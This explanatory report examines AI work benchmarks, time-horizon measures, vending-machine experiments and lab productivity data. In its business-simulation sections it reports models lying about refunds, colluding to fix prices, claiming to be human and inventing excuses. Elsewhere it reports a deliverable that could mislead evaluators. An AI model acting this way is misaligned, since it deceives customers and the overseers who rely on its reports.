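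The newest APEX-Agents figure comes from *APEX Benchmarks*, the leaderboard run by Mercor, which made the test. The leaderboard links to a revised version of the tasks, so part of the rise from 30 to 75.5 per cent may come from the revision. Scores also depend on the settings used. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a study of which tools suit such tasks, says its scores are not directly comparable with those on the public leaderboard, where models use their maximum reasoning effort and a newer version of the software. Such changes probably don't explain most of the 45-point rise, though.

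*The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the newest Remote Labor Index scores, from comparisons published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3 per cent and GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8 per cent.

### Thirty-eight projects

Claude Fable 5 had the best score in July 2026, at 15.8 per cent (38 of 240 projects). The formula used earlier for GPT-4.5's win rate gives a standard error of √(0.158 × 0.842 / 240), or about 0.024, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 11 to 20 per cent. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent (99 projects), with an interval from about 35 to 48 per cent.

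Scale AI runs the evaluations, and its leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, states that the automation rate has no confidence interval. That is defensible if the score is used only to report how many of these 240 projects the model completed. But anyone who uses it to judge freelance work in general is treating the projects as a sample, and a different 240 would have given a somewhat different result. A confidence interval would show how much the score might vary between such samples, but it couldn't correct for the types of work that the index leaves out.

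Small gaps between models therefore mean very little. At launch, the leader, an AI agent called Manus, had completed six projects, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in last place, had completed two. In November, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were one project apart. But the rise in the best score from six projects to 38 and then 99 is far too large to be due to chance.

Some reports, including the newsletter Import AI (2026), gave Fable 5's score as 16.1 per cent. The likely explanation, from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *AI打工大排行* (2026), is that American export controls interrupted the evaluation when Fable 5 had results for only 218 of the 240 projects. Its score would have been 14.6 per cent if it had failed the rest. Both figures fit 35 successes. The current leaderboards show 15.8 per cent, which is 38 successes out of 240 and would make sense if the testers later finished the remaining 22 projects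 and three passed.

The early scores would also have been lower if projects had been weighted by value instead of counted equally. Manus's six successes were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2 per cent, about half its automation rate.

### Better models or better conditions

As the models improved, the testers also gave them better working conditions. Brand and Burnham report that models in the first round had one hour for each project, on computers that lacked much of the relevant software. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 they had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs. The new scaffold also included a second agent, which inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. The center, a non-profit, developed the index with Scale AI.

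The spending limit also rose, from $30 per project to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. The $150 limit is three quarters of what the median client paid a freelancer, although the testers set the limits so that most projects wouldn't reach them. A limit in dollars makes scores depend on prices. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a price cut, so the same budget would now buy more work.

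The new conditions are fairer, since one hour is very little for a project that took a person 29 hours. But they make it hard to say how much of the rise from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent came from better models. Some evidence suggests that a good part of it did. The testers told Brand and Burnham that they had already extended the time limit and added software when they evaluated Claude Opus 4.5, which still completed only nine projects. In July, Opus 4.8 completed 20 and Fable 5 completed 38 with the same scaffold, though Fable 5 could spend three times as much. Running Opus 4.5 again under the July conditions would show how much the second agent and the bigger budget contributed.

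### Why one model scored 71, 23 and 2.5 per cent

In tests run within a few months of each other, GPT-5.2 scored 71 per cent on GDPval, 23 per cent on APEX-Agents and 2.5 per cent on the Remote Labor Index. Its reasoning settings differed between the tests, but that can't explain a gap of almost 70 points.

Task length does not seem to explain why scores differ between these benchmarks. The tasks took people about two hours on average in APEX-Agents, seven in GDPval and 29 in the Remote Labor Index. Yet GPT-5.2 scored 48 points lower on APEX-Agents than on GDPval. The Center for AI Safety also found that models did no worse on the Remote Labor Index projects that had taken people longer.

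The kind of product matters more. GDPval and APEX-Agents mostly require text or office documents, and 88 per cent of APEX-Agents tasks require only a written message. The Remote Labor Index mostly requires visual or audio products, and the models of 2025 were bad at checking such work. When the index launched, evaluators found poor quality in 46 per cent of the AI's deliverables, missing parts in 36 per cent and corrupt or unusable files in 18 per cent. Some videos lasted eight seconds instead of the eight minutes the client had requested. The few successes included sound effects for a video game, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

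The software available to the models made this worse. Popular programs such as Photoshop don't run on the Linux desktops that the testers used, so models had to use less capable substitutes. In another scaffold they relied on a separate video generator, Veo 3, which often got written text wrong, so a low score could reflect Veo's weaknesses as well as the model's. In APEX-Agents, by contrast, Brand and Burnham count 79 tools and suspect that they got in the way, because many were unfamiliar versions of programs that models could already use.

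The tests also differ in how much help the request gives. In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, the model receives only the files it needs, while in APEX-Agents it has to search for them, without access to the web. Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's requests to 42 per cent of their length, removing details such as where to find the data in a file. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. A high GDPval score is therefore partly due to the work of whoever wrote the request.

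APEX-Agents was also designed to be hard. Its developers could test draft tasks on leading models and revise them in response, so a low score at launch partly reflects their skill at finding weaknesses. The score would probably have been higher if they had kept every task they first thought of, even though the models would have been no more useful to a bank.

Finally, success means something different on each test. In GDPval, the model has to match one professional's attempt, so it can win with a flawed quotation if the professional's is worse. An APEX-Agents answer fails if it misses one requirement out of ten. A model could therefore do equally useful work on both tests and get very different scores.

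### When experts disagree

GDPval's expert graders often disagreed about the same piece of work. Patwardhan and colleagues counted two verdicts as full agreement if they were the same, half if one was a tie, and none if they were opposite. By this measure, the graders agreed 71 per cent of the time. Two graders tossing coins would agree 50 per cent of the time, so the experts were less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

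Some of this disagreement is reasonable, since one nurse may want a short care plan where another wants more detail. Random disagreement pulls every score towards 50 per cent, whichever side is ahead. Suppose that each grader prefers the worse piece of work 18 times in 100 by chance. Two such graders would agree about 70 per cent of the time, which is close to the real figure. A model whose work was better on 87.5 per cent of tasks would then score 0.875 × 0.82 + 0.125 × 0.18, or 74 per cent. This example ignores ties and assumes that one piece is always better, but it shows that a score of 74 per cent could understate how good a model is.

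A preference that graders share is a bigger problem than random error, because adding graders doesn't remove it. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score at launch and did especially well on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was more accurate. The researchers then prompted GPT-5 to check its files carefully, mostly for formatting, and its win rate rose by five points. Serious formatting errors in its slides fell from 86 to 64 per cent. Graders are right to count layout, since clients care about it too, but a good-looking document may make them less likely to notice a wrong figure.

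Other experts reviewed a sample of the tasks where GPT-5's work had lost to the professional's. They thought GPT-5's work was better in about 23 per cent of cases. They judged it unfit for use in another 29 per cent, including about 3 per cent where using it would have been catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis. In most of the remaining cases it was usable but worse than the professional's.

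OpenAI also trained a model to do the grading. It agreed with the experts 66 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent agreement among the experts themselves. If coin-tossing would give 50 per cent, the automated grader was 16 points above chance and the experts were 21. The grader agreed with the experts less often about work by OpenAI's stronger models, possibly because models tend to favour their own output. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider it a full substitute for experts.

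The judge in APEX-Agents looks far more reliable. Vidgen and colleagues compared its verdicts with people's on 747 checklist items, and it matched them on 98.5 per cent. It rejected 4 of the 212 items that people had accepted and accepted 7 of the 535 that they had rejected. Even these small errors add up, because an answer has to meet every requirement. If the judge wrongly rejects 1.9 per cent of good items (4 of 212) and its errors are independent, a perfect answer to a task with four items has about a 7 per cent chance of failing.

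This accuracy depends on statements that are easy to check, such as whether a ratio is correct to two decimal places. Mazeika and colleagues tried checklists for the Remote Labor Index but abandoned them because a design could meet every item and still look amateurish. They asked evaluators for an overall judgement instead.

Those evaluators agreed 94.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent in GDPval, but this doesn't show that they could recognise good work. Nearly all the AI's work failed at launch, and people who reject nearly everything will usually agree even if they choose at random. If two evaluators each passed a random 2.5 per cent of projects, they would agree about 95 per cent of the time, almost always because both had rejected the work. It is more reassuring that Mazeika and colleagues audited every AI deliverable that had passed.

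Agreement between evaluators will be a better check on their verdicts now that models pass more often, because at a pass rate of 41 per cent, random verdicts would agree only about 52 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work becomes more complex, and say that using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time could help. The first evaluators spent an average of 11 minutes on each comparison.

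### The picture of the bathroom

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that was supposed to open both versions of a project and inspect them as a client would. The researchers adjusted its pass threshold until it matched human verdicts on four earlier systems, whose work had passed 3.3 per cent of the time overall. They then used the judge to evaluate two newer models.

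| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 projects) | 17.9% (43 projects) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 projects) | 18.8% (45 projects) |

The judge passed 43 of the GPT-5.5 projects, but people accepted only 15, so at least 28 of the judge's passes were wrong by the human standard. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it is useful for spotting progress but not for estimating how much work AI can do.

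One of GPT-5.5's projects shows what such a judge can miss. The client supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and asked for a clean plan, some furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model it delivered with the picture was a crude, misshapen block without surface textures. An evaluator who opened the 3D file would see at once that the picture didn't come from it, but might well approve the work after looking only at the picture. The client would then discover the problem when they asked to see the room from another angle.

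Interrogators in the San Diego Turing tests made a similar mistake when they judged witnesses by typos and casual phrases. In both cases, the judge relied on something that usually accompanies the quality being judged but is much easier to produce. An evaluator can open the file, but an interrogator has only the conversation and must think of a question that will expose the machine.

The center's explanation is that the judge, like the models it judges, is not good at operating professional software. The new scaffold may have contributed too. Its second agent kept sending work back until it approved the work or the money ran out, so the finished work had already been through a review much like the automated judge's. The remaining faults would tend to be ones that an AI reviewer misses. If this is right, testers will have to compare an automated judge with people again whenever they change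 the models or the scaffold.

### The cost of checking

Someone who uses a model for real work usually has no professional's version to compare with the result, so they have to check it from scratch. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that an expert took 404 minutes on average to do a GDPval task and 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt at one. If the attempt isn't good enough, the expert has spent those 109 minutes and still has to do the task.

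GPT-5 produced its work in about four and a half minutes, about 90 times as fast as a person. An expert using the model also spends 109 minutes checking the work, and 404 minutes doing the task themselves if the work isn't good enough. With a win rate of 39 per cent, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, so the expert works only about 12 per cent faster than without the model. The break-even win rate is about 28 per cent, so GPT-4o, at 12.5 per cent, would have slowed the expert down. If checking took just as long, a model whose work was good enough 74 per cent of the time would reduce the total to about 219 minutes, a little over half of what the expert would need alone.

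This calculation leaves out the cost of a disastrous mistake that the expert fails to catch. It also counts every rejected attempt as worthless, although repairing one could often take an expert less time than starting again.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent on the marking scheme in October 2026. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later tested six models, including the two in its title, and found that none met the standard for an employee. Epoch AI is one small organisation with its own idea of good work, but its graders know what they need the work for, whereas a hired evaluator with 20 minutes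 and a brief written by someone else has to guess.

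## Does doing separate tasks amount to doing a job?

People disagree about whether a model could do an accountant's job if it matched accountants on every task they wrote for GDPval. Some think a job is a bundle of tasks, so a system that can do every task on a complete list can do the job, and one that can do 60 per cent of the list is 60 per cent of the way there. Others think a list of tasks leaves out most of the job, which is deciding what needs doing, finding out what the client wants, fitting the work in with other people's, and checking it.

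Defenders of the bundle view can fairly reply that asking a client what she means is also a task, which a tester can add to the list. But some of the work is hard to separate from the rest. If twenty more guests accept a wedding invitation, the caterer has to realise that this affects the fish order and the number of waiters and plates needed, and that the venue's oven may now be too small. A system might order fish and draw up rotas perfectly when asked, but still leave the wedding short of food and waiters if nobody told it to change the plans.

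Brand and Burnham argued in February 2026 that high scores on GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index would not show that AI can do whole jobs, because the tasks are too self-contained. An office worker, unlike a model in these tests, would go back to the client several times and have to keep in mind the firm's policies and its goals for the year. They expect models that master these benchmarks to change people's jobs more than replace them, as coding agents have done for programmers. People would spend less time producing work and more time planning it, delegating it and checking the results.

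Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, reaches a similar position, though he starts from a more generous view of AI. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and he thinks Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. But he points out that this definition excludes most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

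### Ten steps at 90 per cent

Even if a job were only a series of tasks, a high score on each wouldn't guarantee a high score on the whole. Suppose a job has ten steps, a system gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, and one uncorrected mistake spoils the result. If the mistakes are independent, the system finishes the job correctly about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰).

People often make mistakes at work but still finish most jobs, because they notice and fix many of them. Suppose the system can retry a step once if it notices an error, and the retry also succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The table shows how much this helps.

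| Share of errors noticed | Success per step | Success on all ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 35% |
| Half | 94.5% | 57% |
| Four fifths | 97.2% | 75% |
| All | 99% | 90% |

A system that detects four fifths of its errors therefore succeeds more than twice as often as one that detects none, even though both do the individual steps equally well. A benchmark that scores each step separately, without letting the system return to it, would give both the same score.

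Models have not been good at noticing their own errors. The Center for AI Safety found that agents working on freelance projects overrated their work and rarely reviewed it critically, so it added the second agent, which sent work back for changes and improved the results. In the table's terms, this critic moved the system down a row or two, but only for the kinds of error it could detect.

The 35 per cent also depends on the mistakes being independent. If a system failed every step of one job in ten and no steps of the others, it would still get 90 per cent of steps right and would finish 90 per cent of jobs. Real systems are probably somewhere in between, since some jobs are much harder for them than others. A tester therefore can't use a system's average score on the steps to work out how often it will finish a job, and has to let it attempt the whole job.

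### How long a task can a model do?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gives models whole tasks of different lengths and measures how often they succeed at each length. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the human completion time at which its predicted chance of success is 50 per cent.

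The curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 per cent horizon and β says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on half of 8-hour tasks, on 80 per cent of 2-hour tasks and on 20 per cent of 32-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon is therefore 2 hours.

An 8-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and the model usually finishes them much faster. Its chance of success also varies among 8-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The parts of a long task also have to depend on one another. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, whereas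 tracking down a fault in a complicated program can count as a long task, because each repair exposes the next problem.

Horizons have grown very quickly. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, about twelve. In January she had guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. METR's newest results, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), come from a set of tasks that includes much longer ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year.

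The trend is more certain than any single figure. Opus 4.6's horizon of twelve hours had a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly every task in the old set and too few long ones remained to show where it would fail. The old set had about 230 tasks, and METR (2026) noted that none was longer than 30 hours. The new set has longer tasks, but their human times are mostly estimates, since few people will spend a month on a task just to be timed. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler recalculated the earlier results in several ways to allow for doubts about the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. But the horizons rose by 28 to 47 per cent when the calculation accounted for people's failed attempts, and a consistent error in the human times could change them by a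 factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Multiplying the length of a task by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

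METR gives three reasons why an 8-hour horizon would not mean that AI can do all jobs. Its tasks come from a few technical fields. Most jobs involve other people and have results that no program can score. And the professionals whose work set the task times were new to each task, so someone who knows the project well may finish a two-hour METR task much faster. In METR's earlier work, models did worse on messier tasks. They also did worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

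METR added some tasks of that kind in November. It asked models to design new tests of AI that its researchers could use, and the staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are few of these tasks, and the results are improving. Models' designs were "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and those of Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above" it. Still, designing a good test means deciding what is worth measuring, which is close to what the second side means by the job.

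### When longer isn't harder

METR's measure assumes that work that takes people longer is harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety checked this on the Remote Labor Index in July 2026, once models were completing enough projects to make a check possible. It grouped the projects by how long they had taken freelancers and found that the models' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. The center concluded that it could not give a time horizon for freelance work.

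The best model completed only 38 of the 240 projects, so the check could have missed a moderate decline. If we split the projects into four equal groups of 60, each has about nine or ten successes, so its success rate is uncertain by about nine percentage points either way. But a decline as steep as the one in METR's software tasks would probably have been visible, particularly as several models showed the same flat line.

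The two findings can both be right, because the index mixes many kinds of work. The center gives the examples of transcribing music and trying out a video game as it runs, which a skilled person does quickly but the models couldn't do. It also cites digital art and coding, which can take a person hours and a model minutes. A model might do worse on longer projects within both programming and transcription, yet its overall results might not decline with project length if more of the long projects were programming.

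This limits what an employer can learn from a horizon of a week. The horizon is a good guide to how large a piece of software she can hand over, but she can learn little from it about other kinds of work, and a job usually contains several kinds. An events manager who could write a ticketing system by herself but couldn't hear that the band was out of tune would have a long horizon and still do part of her job badly.

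### Running a business

In the tests so far, someone else has always chosen the task. In an open-ended test, the model has an aim, such as making money, and must find the tasks itself. Suleyman's million-dollar challenge would be such a test, and several experimenters have tried smaller versions with a vending machine.

Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of the company Andon Labs published *Vending-Bench* in 2025. A model runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying $2 a day for the site. It has to find suppliers, email them orders, stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. These tasks are easy individually but hard to keep up over hundreds of simulated days, because the model can see only a small part of the record at once and has to rely on notes. The score is what the business is worth at the end.

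The best model of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged about $2,200 over five runs, while a person who tried the simulation one time finished with $844. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. Every model had runs that failed, and these failures weren't especially common when the model's memory filled up. Typically the model acted as if a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, tried to sell goods it didn't have, and then gave a far-fetched explanation for the failure. In one run Sonnet treated the business as closed and tried to report the continuing $2 charge to the FBI as a cybercrime.

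The ten-step sum doesn't capture this kind of failure, in which one error leads to the next. A wrong date in an order is a small mistake, and a shopkeeper who found the shelf empty would look for the parcel. Sonnet instead based later decisions on the mistake.

Anthropic and Andon Labs also had a version of Claude run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, with people doing the physical work. Anthropic reports in *Project Vend* (2025) that the model was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests but lost money. It sold tungsten cubes for less than they cost and let customers talk it into discounts. When someone offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. For about a day, it also claimed to be a person and promised to deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

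In a second phase later in 2025, with newer models and better tools, the shop mostly stopped losing money. One of the most useful changes was requiring the model to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price, a rule that a new shop assistant might also need. The model was still easy to take advantage of. In December 2025, reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* persuaded a similar machine in their newsroom to give away its stock, and the machine ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

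Models have since got much better at the simulation. A harder version, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who overcharge. Gemini 3 Pro averaged about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000. Opus 4.6 earned some of its money unethically. It told a customer a refund was coming but never sent it, and in a version with several competing machines it arranged with its rivals to fix prices.

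An employer may care more about whether a system can get through an ordinary workday than about whether it can make a lot of money. ORGWorld simulates nine-hour workdays in which duties change during the day and the model has to follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 per cent of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 per cent, while 13 of the 18 models tested completed fewer than 20 per cent. A couple of the newest models seem able to get through a whole workday often, while most others rarely can. This would fit the arithmetic of the ten steps, since a modest improvement in each step makes a large difference to the whole.

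Unlike a fixed task, an open-ended test can show whether a system notices that something needs doing, whether it can recover from its own bad decisions weeks later, and how it behaves when people try to cheat it. Chen and colleagues conceded that language models don't act unprompted. The shop experiments cast some doubt on that, because a model that is told only to run a shop, and then decides for itself to drop a slow-selling line, is doing much that nobody prompted.

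These tests are hard to score, however. Testers usually count money, so a model scores higher if it keeps a refund it owes. Profit also depends on the market, so a shop that failed in an office full of AI researchers who enjoy asking for tungsten cubes might have done well at a railway station. Testers can't repeat the same month with another model, because the customers will have learnt what works. Simulations can be repeated, but a model may do well in them by learning the habits of the simulated customers. Each run is long and expensive, so testers do few of them, and with five runs per model, one collapse can change the ranking.

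### What happens in AI laboratories

Workplaces provide a different sort of evidence, because people there give models tasks that they need done. The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, which covers the company's own researchers and their coding agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results. Working without human intervention, agents completed an estimated 23 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours in March 2026, and 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

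Success depended heavily on the kind of task. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of tasks writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). This makes the rise since March harder to interpret, because researchers also changed what they delegated. If a researcher split her tasks evenly between the two kinds, agents would complete 52 per cent. If she learnt what they were good at and made four fifths of the tasks monitoring, they would complete 68 per cent without having improved.

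These success rates are far below what METR's horizons might suggest. The technology writer Ramez Naam stresses this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compares how long a task can be before the success rate falls below 80 per cent, and finds that estimates based on METR's measure are 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as the figure from Google's. According to Faisal, Naam's workplace horizons are about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google.

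METR's formula gives much the same answer. With 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middles of OpenAI's two bands, a curve with h at 2.2 hours and β at 0.66 passes through both October figures and reaches 80 per cent at about 16 minutes. But the 16 minutes is extrapolated from tasks ten times as long, and it depends on the 80 per cent threshold. At 50 per cent, the workplace horizon is 2.2 hours, about an eighteenth of the horizon METR reports for models like GPT-6 Astra, which is a working week.

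Impossible tasks could explain some of the gap, an objection Naam lists among the replies to his article. Researchers try experiments that may not work, and no agent can succeed at one that was bound to fail. If 15 per cent of the tasks were impossible, agents would have completed 54 and 41 per cent of the possible ones in the two bands, and the same calculation would give an 80 per cent horizon of about 34 minutes. That doubles the horizon, which is a large correction but far smaller than the 33-fold gap.

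More of the gap probably comes from whose hours are counted. METR counts the time a capable person new to the project would need with clear instructions, while OpenAI presumably counts the time of someone who already knows the code and the project. A newcomer might need a day for work that takes that person an hour. To that extent the two measures don't contradict each other, and Naam's title is too strong. His figures do show, as METR has also said, that METR's horizon shouldn't be read as the length of real work an employer can hand over.

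With this low β, doubling the length of a task at OpenAI cut success only from 46 to 35 per cent. If agents had a constant chance of going wrong in each hour, success would have fallen to about 21 per cent (0.46²). Much of what makes real work hard for agents must therefore be something other than its length, as on the Remote Labor Index.

Judgement may be part of what separates a job from a set of tasks. The researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' judgement about research and complained of "AI slop", meaning plentiful work of poor quality. They said people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the interviewers asked about, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce important insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

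Agents can be very useful without being able to do the job. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would give up 40 per cent of their team in exchange for three months' access to the best agents. The choice was hypothetical, so respondents may have offered to give up more colleagues than they would in practice. Even so, the result suggests that agents were doing very valuable work for teams that still needed most of their members.

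Anthropic instead measures the share of its research and development work that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Claude produced some of the ratings behind that figure, so someone else needs to check it. If the figure is right, Claude is no longer only carrying out steps that a person has laid out.

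### Faster work and slow statistics

The easiest way to find out whether AI makes people more productive is by experiment. In the first half of 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on software they knew well, and randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, although afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. People's impressions of their own speed, including those of people who sell AI, are therefore not a reliable guide.

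That result is about the models of early 2025. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot did not include a comparison with people working without AI, and everyone worked on one well-defined task of the kind AI does best.

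In an ordinary company the gain would be smaller, because only part of the work speeds up. If a programmer spends half her week writing code and AI makes that part 1.8 times as fast, she finishes the week's work in 78 per cent of the time. If the other half is meetings and checking that AI doesn't speed up, she will still need at least 50 per cent of the time, however fast the coding becomes. People who think a job consists mainly of clarifying and checking should therefore expect a smaller gain from better models.

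A whole laboratory may nevertheless be speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. The assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the explanation.

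Studies of the wider economy have found much less, but most of them cover older models. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, followed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations through 2024 and found practically no effect on earnings or hours. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13 per cent relative to others, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen. This could be because firms give beginners self-contained tasks and have experienced workers decide what needs doing. But other changes, such as higher interest rates, may have affected the same young workers, and economists still disagree about how much of the fall is due to AI.

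Economic statistics lag behind what AI can do. Statisticians publish figures months after the events, and researchers need longer to analyse them, while the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 16 to 41 per cent between July and November. Firms also take time to adopt a system and longer to reorganise around it. National averages can also hide large gains in a few firms. Suppose one firm in ten uses AI seriously, and AI doubles the speed of 30 per cent of the work in those firms. That saves 1.5 per cent of the country's working hours, which a statistician could easily mistake for an ordinary good year.

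Weak economic figures can't refute a claim that AI is able to do people's jobs. AI would have little effect on a country's economy if it couldn't do the jobs, but also if it could and employers didn't trust it or the law required a human signature. Strong figures don't prove the claim either, since an economy can grow because firms are building data centres, regardless of what the AI running in them can do.

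Slow adoption can explain continued hiring only for so long. If a system that could do every task on a list of a bookkeeper's duties had been available for ten years at a tenth of her wages, and small firms that were free to use it still hired as many bookkeepers as before, we would have to suspect that the list left out part of the job.

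## Do scores on different tests rise together?

A bookkeeper who does well in an accounting exam can usually also learn a firm's software and write a tactful letter to a customer who hasn't paid, though the exam tested neither. Employers rely on this when they hire people by their qualifications. If the AI systems that did best on one test also did best on very different ones, a single good test could indicate general ability, and it would hardly matter whether testers chose conversation or paid work. Otherwise, testers would have to check each ability separately.

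### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise exactly in step, and 0 means they show no tendency to rise together. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50.

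Spearman proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence or *g*, explained the pattern. These invented scores show what such a quantity does.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Jigsaws | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 16 | 15 | 14 | 15 |
| Ben | 13 | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| Carol | 11 | 9 | 13 | 11 |
| Dev | 8 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Ed | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The mean score on each test is 11. We can measure how much the scores vary by squaring each score's distance from 11 and adding up the fifteen squares, which gives 134. If we replace each person's three scores with that person's average, so that Ana gets 15 on every test, the total is 120. One number per person therefore accounts for about 90 per cent of the variation. The rest comes from differences between a person's own scores, such as Carol being better at jigsaws than at arithmetic.

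Researchers do much the same with real scores, but they weight the tests so that the single number accounts for as much of the variation as possible. They call this number the general factor, and in people it usually accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variation. The share depends on the number of tests as well as on how closely they correlate. If *k* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the general factor accounts for (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of the variation. For the same correlation, the share is therefore higher with fewer tests. At a correlation of 0.5, it is 54 per cent with twelve tests and 60 per cent with five.

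Psychologists still disagree about what causes the general factor. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, lists several explanations that don't involve a single underlying ability. Each test may draw on many small mental processes, with any two tests sharing some of them. Abilities may also help one another grow, as when a child who reads well learns more from a maths textbook. An employer doesn't need to know which explanation is right, because the correlation holds among the people who apply for jobs. The cause matters more for machines, because developers choose which abilities to work on and could break the correlation with their next model.

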